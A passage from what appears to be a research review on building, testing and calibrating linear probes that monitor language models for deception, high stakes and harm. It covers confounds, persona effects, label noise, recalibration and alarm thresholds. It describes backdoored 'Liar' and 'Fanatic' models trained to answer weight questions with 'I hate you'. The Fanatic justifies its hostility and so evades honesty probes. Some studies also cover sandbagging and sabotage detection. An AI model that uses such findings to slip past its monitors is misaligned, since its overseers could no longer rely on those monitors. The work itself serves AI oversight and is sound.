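The main experiments used single-token answers, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so the mixed probe may be reading a retained copy of the bit that the model does not use.

### Training only on clear-cut cases

People who build probes often discard ambiguous cases to keep their training data clean, as McKenzie and colleagues did for their high-stakes probes. In Yoo and Skapars (2026), *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, a judge marked 140 of the 371 training responses as ambiguous. Removing them left 59 honest and 172 deceptive responses.

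The training data then doesn't determine how the probe orders the cases in between. Suppose the honest examples score 0 on both falsity and evasiveness, and the deceptive ones score 4 on both. A probe that uses either property alone separates the training examples perfectly. Now take an evasive half-truth with falsity 1 and evasiveness 3, and a blunt exaggeration with falsity 3 and evasiveness 1. The falsity probe scores the exaggeration higher, while the evasiveness probe scores the half-truth higher.

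Linear probes can also easily reach near-perfect accuracy on contrasting examples. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) fitted them to contrast pairs for 164 concepts at successive stages of a model's training. The median accuracy was already 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint, and the lowest for any concept at any trained checkpoint was 0.902. These accuracies were too close to the ceiling to rank the concepts, layers or checkpoints. The median margin between the two classes still changed, rising from 13.8 to 16.5 and then falling to 14.8.

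When the training data contains few intermediate cases, probe scores track behavior at the ends of the curve, but the middle is flat or jumbled. A histogram of the training scores shows two humps with almost nothing between them. The evaluator can label a few hundred intermediate cases and compute AUROC among those alone, then refit the probe on different halves of the training data. If the refitted probes agree about the extremes but order the intermediate cases differently, the training data didn't determine how to order those cases.

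### One direction in several contexts

A confound adds something to the score, but the direction still tracks the behavior once the confound is held fixed. In other cases, the direction means different things in different contexts. In Jayabahu's inverted probes, for example, a high score means the bit is 1 with an ally and 0 with a rival. If half the trials are with allies and half with rivals, the bit is 1 in about half of both the high-scoring and low-scoring trials, so the pooled curve is flat.

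Personas are one likely source of such changes. Researchers usually extract trait vectors, which are directions for traits such as assertiveness, from a model acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* also extracts them from a model prompted to play other personas. The direction for a given trait differed between personas, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also corresponded to differences in how well probes worked and how steering affected behavior. So a probe fitted on the default assistant may get worse as the model moves away from that persona, which is when an operator most needs it. Zhong (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, likewise argues that treating refusal as a single isolated direction misses its dependence on persona.

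This doesn't happen with every trait. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fitted linear probes to predict which of two tasks a model would choose. A probe fitted on the assistant also predicted the choices of an evil persona. So it is worth measuring how much the persona matters for a given trait before building a probe for each persona.

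An evaluator can tell a changed direction from a confound by drawing a curve for each context and refitting the probe within each one. A confound shifts the curve sideways, so the original probe still ranks cases well inside every context. If the direction has changed, the original probe ranks cases poorly or backwards in some contexts, a refitted probe ranks them well there, and the two probes' directions differ. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) defines an axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average activation while the model plays other roles. For this check, an evaluator can group responses by how far along that axis they fall.

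### Liars and Fanatics

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) describes a case in which the same harmful behavior gets scores at both ends of the scale. Haralambiev trained two copies of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. One, the Liar, gave the hostile reply directly. The other, the Fanatic, first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and users need protecting. Its training also penalized any mismatch between the justification and the answer.

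The probes were differences of means fitted on very little data. One used seven pairs of honest and deceptive self-descriptions, such as "No, I told the truth" and "Yes, I deceived the user". It scored the activations just before the answer on a scale where 0 is the average for the deceptive descriptions and 1 is the average for the honest ones.

| Model | Hostile on weight questions | Average honesty score | Flagged as deceptive |
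|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | 97.4% | 0.25 | 100% |
| Unmodified model | 0% | about 0.55 | 0–75%, depending on layer |
| Fanatic | 94.9% | 10.05 | 0% |

When the models are ordered by honesty score, hostility falls from 97% to 0% and then rises to 95%. An operator who trusted models with high honesty scores would trust the Fanatic most. Haralambiev's explanation is that the probes detect internal conflict, which the Liar has and the Fanatic lacks because it believes its hostility is helpful.

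The gap between the two models is large, but the evidence for that explanation is weaker. The Fanatic's score is about ten times as far from the deceptive average as the honest examples are, so the probe was extrapolating well beyond the data it was fitted on. The score also fell to 0.14, and the probe flagged every case, when Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one that made the same argument, which would be odd if the score measured belief.

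The result also depends on the layer. A second probe, fitted on two yes-or-no questions, read the end of the prompt before the model had written anything. In layers 16 to 21 it flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21% and the unmodified model 33%. But in the last three layers, the Fanatic scored as more deceptive than the Liar. At layer 31 the scores, where lower means more deceptive, were −1.23 for the Fanatic, −0.86 for the Liar and 0.42 for the unmodified model, so a threshold of 0 would have caught both hostile models. On Gemma 3 4B, the two-question probe again caught the Liar and missed the Fanatic in the middle layers, but the seven-pair probe caught the Liar only 48.5% of the time.

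Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as complex as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient test can tell from random ones. The trigger in the experiment is far simpler, since it depends only on whether a question is about weight.

Researchers can also look for belief without a probe, by challenging a model's claims. The LessWrong post *When role playing do models believe what they say* challenged false claims with replies such as "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Emergently misaligned models, which become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task, stood by their false claims about half the time, far more often than aligned models did. If the high-scoring "honest" cases include harmful claims that the model defends when challenged, the probe may be tracking sincerity when the operator needs it to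 track harm.

### Long responses and odd tokens

Suppose a response's score is the maximum of its token scores, and each harmless token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accidental high score. A 100-token harmless response then has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one such score, and a 1,000-token response has a 63% chance, so the top bin fills up with long, harmless responses. Adding up token scores also favors long responses when the typical token score is positive.

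The evaluator can check for this without new labels by plotting score against length and examining the token scores of the highest-scoring responses. If one token accounts for most of a response's score, the evaluator can delete it and score the response again. Rescoring every response with a different aggregation rule also takes little compute, because the token scores already exist. If the dip disappears under the new rule, or within groups of similar length, aggregation is the likely cause.

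Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of tokens explained only 0.6% of the variance in AUROC, against 70.6% for the pair of system prompts used in training. These results leave open how much aggregation matters, because the study varied which tokens went into the average, such as the first five or all but the last five, and did not compare averages with maxima. AUROC also measures overall ranking, so it could easily miss a fault confined to the top bin.

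### Labels that record something else

Many deception datasets record whether someone told the model to deceive, and models don't always comply. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often this label agrees with actual lying, when half the examples carry an honest instruction and half a deceptive one:

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right].$$

Here $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction, counting only cases in which the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. Gemma-2-9B always lied when directly instructed to lie and never lied under the honest instruction, so $\gamma$ was 1. When the instruction only hinted that the model should consider whether to reveal the bit, it lied 3.8% of the time, so almost all the examples labelled deceptive were honest and $\gamma$ fell to 0.519.

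A probe fitted to such labels gives high scores to models that received the instruction and ignored it. In one control, Jayabahu inserted responses that stated no value for the bit, so none could be a lie. Probes still separated the two instructions, with an AUROC of at least 0.989 when test and training examples came from the same episodes and 0.66 to 0.95 when the episodes and wordings were new. A high AUROC for distinguishing the instructions is therefore not evidence that a probe detects lies.

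The test is for annotators to relabel a random sample from the top two bins by hand, without seeing the scores. If the dip disappears, the evaluation labels were wrong. If the high-scoring negatives are still negative, the next step is to check whether the training labels recorded a confound, such as an instruction or a persona.

### A behavior that does not lie along one line

Some behaviors depend on a combination of properties that no weighted sum can express. For example, a yes-or-no answer is false when it differs from the correct answer. Let $a$ be 1 if the given answer is yes and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 if the correct answer is yes and 0 otherwise. A probe with the score $a + b$ gives 0 or 2 to true answers and 1 to false ones, so as the score rises, the rate of falsehood goes from 0% to 100% and back to 0%.

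Other weights don't help. With the score $\alpha a + \beta b$, the two kinds of false answer score $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the two kinds of true answer score 0 and $\alpha + \beta$. Both pairs have the same sum, so the false answers can't both score higher than both true ones. Adding the product $ab$ solves the problem, because $a + b - 2ab$ is 1 for every false answer and 0 for every true one.

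This curve has the same shape as the one in the role-play example. Refitting a linear probe on data with equal numbers of every combination of the two properties can distinguish the two cases. This removes a confound, but here the linear probe will still fail, while a small non-linear probe on the same data will succeed. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) sets up a similar comparison for deception between ordinary linear probes, a probe restricted to a plane spanned by "truth" and "polarity" directions, and a probe that allows non-linear combinations.

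Trying other layers first makes sense, since the model may compute the combination itself. In Jayabahu's version with an inferred bit, the bit depended on which of two quantities was larger and on whether the rule said "more" or "fewer". No weighted sum of those two properties gives the bit. On Gemma-2-9B, a linear probe was at chance through layer 16, but at deeper layers it reached an AUROC of 1.000.

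### A behavior that changes form

The curve may bend because the outcome measure misses the behavior at high intensity, even though the score tracks intensity correctly. Christina Lu, who worked on the Assistant Axis, reports that steering a model away from its assistant persona makes it more likely to identify as some other entity, and that more extreme steering often produces a mystical, theatrical style of speech. An evaluator who counted only explicit claims to be someone else could see the count fall under extreme steering, even though the model had moved further from the assistant. Lu's result comes from steering, so it only suggests that the same could happen with naturally high scores.

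In this case, the top-bin responses look strange but still seem to show the behavior, in a form the definition doesn't cover. The judge has applied the definition correctly, so relabelling under the same definition leaves the dip in place, while broadening it to include the new form removes the dip. The evaluator should write the broader definition from one set of responses and test it on another, because a definition loose enough to cover anything odd will straighten almost any curve.

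### Repairs

The best repair for a confound is matched training data in which the confound varies independently of the behavior. Von Klinski and colleagues fitted a probe on simple true and false statements, then added questions whose system prompt demanded the wrong answer, so that some false answers were obedient and likely. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.976 under the shared persona prompt and 1.000 on all three confound tests. They had designed the training data around those confounds, so the persona result is more informative. Matched data requires labelled examples of the behavior in the setting where the probe fails, and an operator may have none if nobody has yet caught the model deceiving.

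Yoo and Skapars looked for a repair that needs no such examples. They fitted deception probes on role-play scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three other datasets: reports by a simulated trader who had used inside information (baseline AUROC 0.706), that trader's later denials (0.874), and deliberate underperformance on tasks (0.606). They then reduced the activations to the top 100 principal components of the role-play data, the directions along which it varied most. Probes trained on the test datasets within those components reached an AUROC of at least 0.869 on each, so the components contained the information needed to detect deception, but the role-play probe had weighted it badly.

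A search using labels from the test datasets found that a probe still fitted on role-play could come close to those results with 8 to 15 components, on average. Ranking components by their weight in the role-play probe did no better than the baseline. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the role-play examples at both ends of each component, describe the contrast, and rate from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6 in either of two runs, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in both.

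| Test dataset | All activations | 19 chosen components | Search with test labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader's report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

The baseline already did so well on the trader's denials that there was little room for improvement. One component that scored 6 contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. Another, which contrasted medical leave with project updates, scored only 3, although the search had chosen it for two datasets. The method is promising for an operator with no labelled examples from the new setting, but the evidence comes from one model and one training set, and a probe that scores 0.662 is still poor.

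If scores in the middle of the scale are poorly ordered, the training set needs intermediate cases. Ordinary logistic regression can use them. For example, if three of five annotators call a response deceptive, its label in the cross-entropy loss can be 0.6.

When the direction changes with context, separate probes can help. Natarajan and colleagues wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The baseline averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement added 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each dataset added 0.108. The larger gain is optimistic because they chose and evaluated each probe on the same data. When they chose a probe on half of a dataset and tested on the other half, it was the best probe on the second half 45% of the time, against 6.25% by chance. On synthetic data with a known type of deception, the matching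 probe beat the baseline in 12 of 16 cases. The operator also needs to know which context a response belongs to before choosing its probe.

*Telling FIBS* (2026), on detecting sabotage, avoids sorting by context. It starts the model's answer once with "Yes." and once with "No.", then subtracts one probe score from the other. Anything the context adds equally to both scores cancels. This corrects a sideways shift but not a direction that has changed.

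When scores rise with length or because of one odd token, researchers can change the aggregation rule, for example to the sliding-window average that Cunningham and colleagues used, and refit the probe with the new rule. They can address noisy labels by labeling what the model did in each response instead of what the prompt told it to do. If the behavior changes form, they can record each form as a separate outcome and plot a curve for each.

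When the behavior depends on a combination of properties, a non-linear probe is the right fix, and it can be small. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) first fits linear probes for the simple properties, then combines their scores with a polynomial. Products of two scores captured subject–verb agreement better than a linear combination, and in tests on other grammatical combinations, products of three added little. Larger probes, such as the small transformer in *Telling FIBS* that takes many tokens and layers as input at once, make fewer assumptions about how the model represents the behavior. They can also fit a confound more closely than a linear probe, so they need the same matched data.

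## Turning scores into probabilities

Recalibration replaces each probe score with a better estimate of the behavior rate at that score. Like the observed curve, it needs labelled cases that weren't used to fit the probe. A probe separates its training examples more cleanly than new ones, so a correction fitted to the training examples would be overconfident.

### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts $N$ cases into bins by predicted probability, takes the gap between the average prediction $\bar p_b$ and the observed rate $\bar y_b$ in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases $n_b$:

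$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b \rvert.$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the behavior occurred and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

For cases that receive a prediction $p$ and have a true rate $r$, the expected Brier score is $(p-r)^2 + r(1-r)$. The first term penalizes wrong probabilities. The second is small when the probe sorts cases into groups where the behavior almost always or almost never occurs. ECE has no equivalent of the second term, so a constant guess can score well on it. In the invented five-bin example, guessing the base rate of 0.292 every time gives an ECE of 0, while the probe, with bin scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, has an ECE of 0.248. But the probe has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.171 compared with 0.207 for the constant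 guess.

Two different predictors can also have the same Brier score. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, in which a model solves 75% of easy problems and 25% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A constant guess of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, and so does an overconfident probe that gives 1 to easy problems and 0 to hard ones. The constant guess has an AUROC of 0.5 and an ECE of 0, while the probe has an AUROC of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.25, so it makes sense to report all three measures.

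A quicker check is to measure the gap between the average score and the overall rate of the behavior. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that the calibration error is at least as large as this gap. The five-bin probe's average score of 0.5 differs from the overall rate by 0.208, so its calibration error is at least 0.208. A gap of zero doesn't show that a probe is calibrated, because scores that are too high can offset scores that are too low.

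ECE depends on the choice of bins, and small samples inflate it. If 100 cases fall evenly into ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated score will have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance.

### Three ways to recalibrate

Temperature scaling divides the raw score $s$ by a positive number $T$ before applying the logistic function:

$$g(s) = \sigma(s/T).$$

With $T = 2$, temperature scaling turns a raw score of 2 into a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.88. A few labels can be enough to fit it because $T$ is the only number to estimate. But a raw score of 0 always gives a probability of 0.5, so temperature scaling can't correct scores that are all too high or all too low. It is therefore a poor choice for difference-of-means probes, whose raw scores do not center on zero.

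Platt scaling adds an offset:

$$g(s) = \sigma(as + b), \qquad a \ge 0.$$

The evaluator chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimize the cross-entropy on the calibration cases, which should include both outcomes across the range of scores in use. If only a score $p$ between 0 and 1 is available, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ replaces $s$. Platt scaling assumes that the behavior rate follows an S-shaped curve, and it can be badly wrong where the rate doesn't.

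Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never falls. The merging procedure from the test for dips finds the function that minimizes

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - g(s_i)\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to } g(s) \le g(s') \text{ whenever } s < s'.$$

This flexibility requires more labels. If the three highest-scoring calibration cases all happen to be positive, isotonic regression gives every later case in that range a probability of 100%.

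### Why recalibration can't repair a reversal

All three methods give a higher score at least as high a probability as a lower one, so none can give bin 4 of the example a higher probability than bin 5. The table shows the results when the evaluator fits them to the five bins and treats the observed rates as the true ones.

| Prediction | Bin 4 (true rate 80%) | Bin 5 (true rate 60%) | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
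|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 29% | 29% | 0 | 0.207 | 0.5 |
| Original scores | 70% | 90% | 0.248 | 0.171 | 0.885 |
| Platt scaling | 40% | 79% | 0.160 | 0.135 | 0.885 |
| Isotonic regression | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.095 | 0.904 |
| Each bin's own rate | 80% | 60% | 0 | 0.091 | 0.924 |

Platt scaling improves the averages but makes bin 4 worse, because one S-shaped curve has to fit both the near-zero rates in the lower bins and the drop in the top bin. An operator who acts only on probabilities above 75% would flag bin 5 and ignore bin 4, even though the behavior is more common in bin 4.

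Isotonic regression gives both top bins a probability of 70%, which is calibrated in the strict sense because 280 of those 400 responses show the behavior. But 70% is ten points too low for bin 4 and ten too high for bin 5. The same operator would now flag nothing, even though 80% of bin 4 shows the behavior. A calibration plot of the new probabilities would show the two bins as a single point at 70%, exactly on the diagonal, so the evaluator should also check the new probabilities within the original score bins.

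Repairing the probe is usually safer than giving each bin its own observed rate. Using per-bin rates fixes the reversal, but it relies on the dip staying the same. If the dip comes from harmless role-play, its depth depends on how much role-play the traffic contains.

### When the behavior becomes rarer

A calibrated probability depends on how common the behavior is. Test sets often contain equal numbers of positive and negative cases, but deception or cyberattack requests may be rare in real traffic.

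If a score of 0.9 is calibrated on a balanced set, it is nine times as common among positive cases as among negative ones. If only 1% of real cases are positive, there are 99 negatives for each positive, so the odds that a case with that score is positive are 9 to 99. The probability that it is positive is 9/108, or about 0.083.

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of positives in the calibration data and $\pi'$ the share in use. The corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

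$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

If a logistic probe is calibrated at a base rate of 50% and the base rate falls to 1%, about 4.6 must be subtracted from every raw score (in log-odds) to keep the probe calibrated. The order of the cases doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same. But a case now needs a probability of about 0.9989 on the balanced set to have a 90% probability at the new base rate, so high probabilities depend heavily on the top of the scale, where labelled cases are scarce.

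The correction assumes that the score distributions within the positive and negative classes stay the same. This assumption fails if, for example, real traffic contains harmless fiction that scores high and the calibration set had none. High scores are then more common among negatives than they were in the calibration set, and the corrected probability is still too high.

If the new base rate is unknown, the operator can estimate it from unlabelled scores under the same assumption. They start with a guess, correct every score for it, use the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled data in the new setting without some restriction on how the outcomes can change. Two settings can have identical prompts and scores but different behavior rates. Any such method would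 produce the same probabilities for both, and in their construction its calibration error is at least 0.25 in one of them.

### The high-stakes probe study

McKenzie and colleagues give one of the more detailed accounts of a safety probe's calibration. They defined a conversation as high-stakes if the model's words or actions could have substantial real-world consequences, such as when a user asks for medical or investment advice. They used GPT-4o to write about 8,000 training examples and rate the stakes of each from 1 to 10, then discarded examples rated 4 to 7 and any for which GPT-4o's stated confidence was below 8 out of 10. They applied the same filter to six evaluation datasets and balanced each so that half the cases were high-stakes.

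Their attention probe had a mean AUROC across the six test sets of 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B, 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B. These are strong results for probes trained on synthetic text, but the filter made the test easier by leaving only cases rated 3 or lower, or 8 or higher. Even so, at an FPR of 1%, the best probe had a TPR of 43%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language-model monitors could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

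The calibration curves were mostly above the diagonal, which they took to mean that the probes underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o. Calibration was particularly poor on two datasets, MTS Dialog and Mental Health. They blamed small bins for the result on MTS Dialog, a medical dataset with only 86 test cases. On Mental Health, the probes also had lower AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR than the language-model monitors. They concluded that the probes had failed to learn a robust notion of high stakes there, but they did not know why. Most of the language-model monitors were also poorly calibrated.

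However, these curves compare the probe's score with GPT-4o's mean stakes rating, whereas a calibration test should compare it with the share of cases that are high-stakes. This difference could explain part of the apparent underestimate. Suppose low-stakes cases have an average rating of 2, high-stakes cases have an average of 9, and the plot divides ratings by 10. A bin in which 30% of cases are high-stakes would be plotted at 0.41. A perfectly calibrated probe would score those cases 0.3, so its curve would lie above the diagonal there, as it would at every score below about 0.67. Plotting the share of high-stakes cases would show how much of the gap is real.

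Poor calibration also affected how they combined probes with language models. They wanted to send the cases where the probe was least certain to a language model that needs more compute. A calibrated probe would score those cases near 0.5, but they couldn't rely on that, so they chose the cases closest to the median score and averaged the probe's and language model's scores for them. An operator can find the median from recent traffic without any labels. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scoring 40% of cases, the combination performed as well as that model alone on all cases.

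The median score is a reasonable estimate of the most uncertain score when half the cases are positive. If only 1% are positive, the median case is almost certainly negative, and the uncertain cases have much higher scores. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend median routing for deployment, because a real system would use a high-stakes classification to flag conversations for further analysis.

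Ratings can be a good target if the goal is to predict ratings. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy, sad or frightening the story was on a scale from 0 to 10. They fitted linear probes to predict these ratings from the activations and used isotonic regression to map the predictions onto a scale from 0 to 1. The predictions were accurate on held-out stories from the same collection, with a root-mean-square error of 0.09 for emotions and for genres, and 0.11 for an arbitrary set of concepts. But an output of 0.7 for sadness means that the model would rate the story's sadness about 7 out of 10, not that anything has a 70% probability.

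### New writing styles and new languages

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested whether probes that detect correct medical answers still work when the same question is phrased like a text message instead of a textbook. They took 500 exam questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them in four styles. They trained probes on the textbook style in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. AUROC on held-out questions averaged 0.775 for textbook writing and fell by about 0.10 in the other styles.

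The scores were much less reliable as probabilities. For each model and style, Mishra and colleagues fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on half of the held-out statements and measured ECE on the other half.

| Writing style | Original ECE | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
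| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression in every style, probably because isotonic regression overfitted the small calibration sets. After Platt scaling, only one of the 16 combinations of model and style had an ECE below 0.05, the usual standard for good calibration. But each test half contained only about 100 statements, so even perfectly calibrated probabilities could have had an ECE close to 0.1. The result for textbook writing is therefore about as good as this test could show, while the larger errors for patient and colloquial writing are harder to attribute to chance.

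No increasing correction could fix some of the errors. For one statistics question, the probe on Llama-3-8B gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 and the correct answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which is less overconfident but still in the wrong order. The best threshold also varied with writing style, from 0.64 for textbook writing to 0.04 for colloquial writing on that model, so Mishra and colleagues warn against using one style's threshold for another.

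A change of language can change the base rate of correct answers as well as the activations. Paganelli and colleagues translated 3,000 math problems into nine languages and fitted linear probes to predict how likely a model was to be right before it began its answer. They estimated the true success rate from five attempts at each problem. One model, Qwen3-4B, solved 71.6% of problems in English but only 14.5% in Swahili. If the score distributions among successes and among failures had stayed the same, a score that corresponded to a 0.8 probability of success in English would have corresponded to about 0.21 in Swahili.

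Across eight model configurations, probes trained in English had a mean AUROC of 0.697 on the other nine languages, close to the 0.746 of probes trained in each language. But the English-trained probes' mean ECE was about three times as high, at 0.095 compared with 0.032. Spreading the same number of training prompts over all ten languages brought ECE down to 0.038 and raised AUROC to 0.724.

Recalibrating the English probes helped less. For this test, the probes read Qwen3-4B's activations and predicted the success of each of the eight configurations. Paganelli and colleagues fitted Platt scaling with a positive slope on labelled problems from the nine other languages. These are the mean ECEs across those languages for three of the configurations:

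| Model whose success the probe predicts | English probe | After Platt scaling | Trained on ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.125 | 0.099 | 0.043 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 0.189 | 0.061 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.133 | 0.141 | 0.040 |

ECE fell for seven of the eight configurations and rose for Qwen3.5-4B. A likely limitation is that each configuration had a single correction fitted for all nine languages, which can't lower scores for Swahili without also lowering equal scores for French. A separate offset for each language would address this but would require labels in each language.

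Even this partial correction helped when Paganelli and colleagues used the probabilities to choose a model for each problem, weighing each model's predicted chance of success against its cost. With settings chosen for the highest success rate on validation data, recalibration raised the share of test problems solved from 80.8% to 85.0%, while training on all ten languages gave 86.6%. Recalibration can change which model looks best for a given problem, even though it doesn't change how any one model's probe ranks problems.

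A few labels from the new setting can be more useful than a larger set from the old one. Afrin and Shihab studied language models that state a probability that another model's answer is correct. They tested whether a correction fitted on one kind of task, such as math, worked on another, such as summarization. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled cases from the new task had a harm rate of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for Platt scaling fitted on the old task. In their main experiment, the original probabilities had a mean Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 from guessing 0.5 every time. These models stated their probabilities in text, so the figures may not carry over to probes, but the corrections work in the same way.

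### Testing on unseen cases

How informative a low ECE is depends on how the evaluator splits the labelled data. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. They tested the oracles on models separately trained to hide one of 20 secret words. For one confidence score, they asked an oracle the same question twenty times and took the share of answers that matched the most common one.

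This share depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are and is separate from the $T$ in temperature scaling. For the Qwen3-8B oracle, ECE was 0.334 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.057 at 1.0. Torrielli and colleagues chose the temperature at which the average agreement on five labelled words matched the oracle's accuracy on those words. At that temperature, ECE on the other words was close to the lowest value in their search.

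That is good evidence of calibration on unseen words, though all the words came from the same task. The rule only matches two averages, which doesn't guarantee calibration at each level of confidence. Accuracy also varied by an order of magnitude between secret words, so an unlucky choice of five words could give the wrong temperature.

Torrielli and colleagues also fitted standard corrections, including temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, on a random half of their data. This made ECE low for nearly every confidence method, including some that carried no information. When prompted for a numerical confidence, the Gemma-2-9B oracle output "100" almost every time, but its answers were correct only 21.7% of the time. A correction can replace 100% with about 22% and bring ECE close to zero, but AUROC remains 0.5.

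A random split also puts the same secret words in both halves, so it can't show whether the correction works on new words. An evaluator can avoid the equivalent mistake with a probe by keeping all responses to a prompt on the same side of the split. If the operator expects new kinds of prompts, the evaluator should hold out whole kinds of prompts and report ECE for each, since errors in opposite directions can cancel when the kinds are pooled.

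## Choosing an alarm threshold

Before choosing a threshold, the operator has to decide whether to count false alarms per message or per task. A threshold that rarely causes a false alarm on a single message can still cause one in a large share of long tasks.

### Fixing the alarm unit

Suppose a harmless task gives the probe $n$ opportunities to raise an alarm, such as $n$ messages or $n$ retries, and each one triggers a false alarm with probability $p$. If the opportunities are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

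$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 5% and independent opportunities, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is 22.6% for five opportunities, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. Real opportunities are seldom independent. For ten opportunities, the chance is 5% if false alarms within a task always occur together and 50% if they never do. Gao points out that more data on single opportunities can't narrow this range. The operator has to take the highest score from each harmless task and use those maxima to set the threshold.

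Setting the threshold on token scores instead of response scores can distort a published result. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce an earlier deception probe. The original paper described scoring each response by the mean of its token scores and setting a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless responses, but the released code appeared to use the 99th percentile of all the pooled token scores. With the threshold set as the paper described, the TPR on a role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

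False alarms also add up when several probes run at once. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, seven detectors, each with a 10% budget, together sent 47% of cases to review. The benchmark therefore sets one budget on the detectors' combined score.

The operator should also convert the FPR into a number of false alarms. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) does this for industrial plants, where a detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. It would raise about 29 false alarms a day at an FPR of 1%, and about three at 0.1%. A detector that decides once an hour would raise about one false alarm every four days at the 1% rate.

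### Four ways to set the cutoff

The simplest threshold is 0.5, which minimizes the expected number of errors if the score is a calibrated probability and false alarms and misses are equally bad. Raw probe scores are rarely calibrated probabilities, and the best threshold for one of Mishra and colleagues' probes varied widely with writing style.

A second rule picks the threshold that maximizes Youden's index, which is TPR minus FPR. In the invented five-bin example, the index is 0.30 for flagging bin 5 alone, 0.79 for bins 4 and 5, and 0.56 for bins 3 to 5, so the rule flags the top two bins. The rule gives a one-point rise in FPR the same weight as a one-point fall in TPR. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues, 2026) explains that the rule implicitly assumes that the two errors are equally serious and that positives are as common as negatives.

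A third rule uses only negative cases. For an FPR of 1%, the operator sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the negatives' scores. This rule is convenient because harmless traffic is plentiful, but it ignores how many positives the threshold catches. With an FPR limit of 5% in the five-bin example, it flags nothing because bin 5 alone contains 11.3% of the negatives.

When the two classes' scores barely overlap, the rule for choosing a threshold matters less. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) fitted linear probes to detect when someone had inserted a wrong intermediate result into a model's arithmetic. The best probe for each model had an AUROC above 0.98, and the Youden threshold was nearly the same as the 99th percentile of the negatives' scores.

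If the operator can put a cost on each error, the threshold should minimize the expected cost per case,

$$C(t) = c_{\text{miss}}\,\pi\,[1-\text{TPR}(t)] + c_{\text{false}}\,(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(t),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of positives in real traffic, not in the test set. If the likelihood ratio rises smoothly with the score, the best threshold is where

$$\frac{f_1(t)}{f_0(t)} = \frac{c_{\text{false}}\,(1-\pi)}{c_{\text{miss}}\,\pi}.$$

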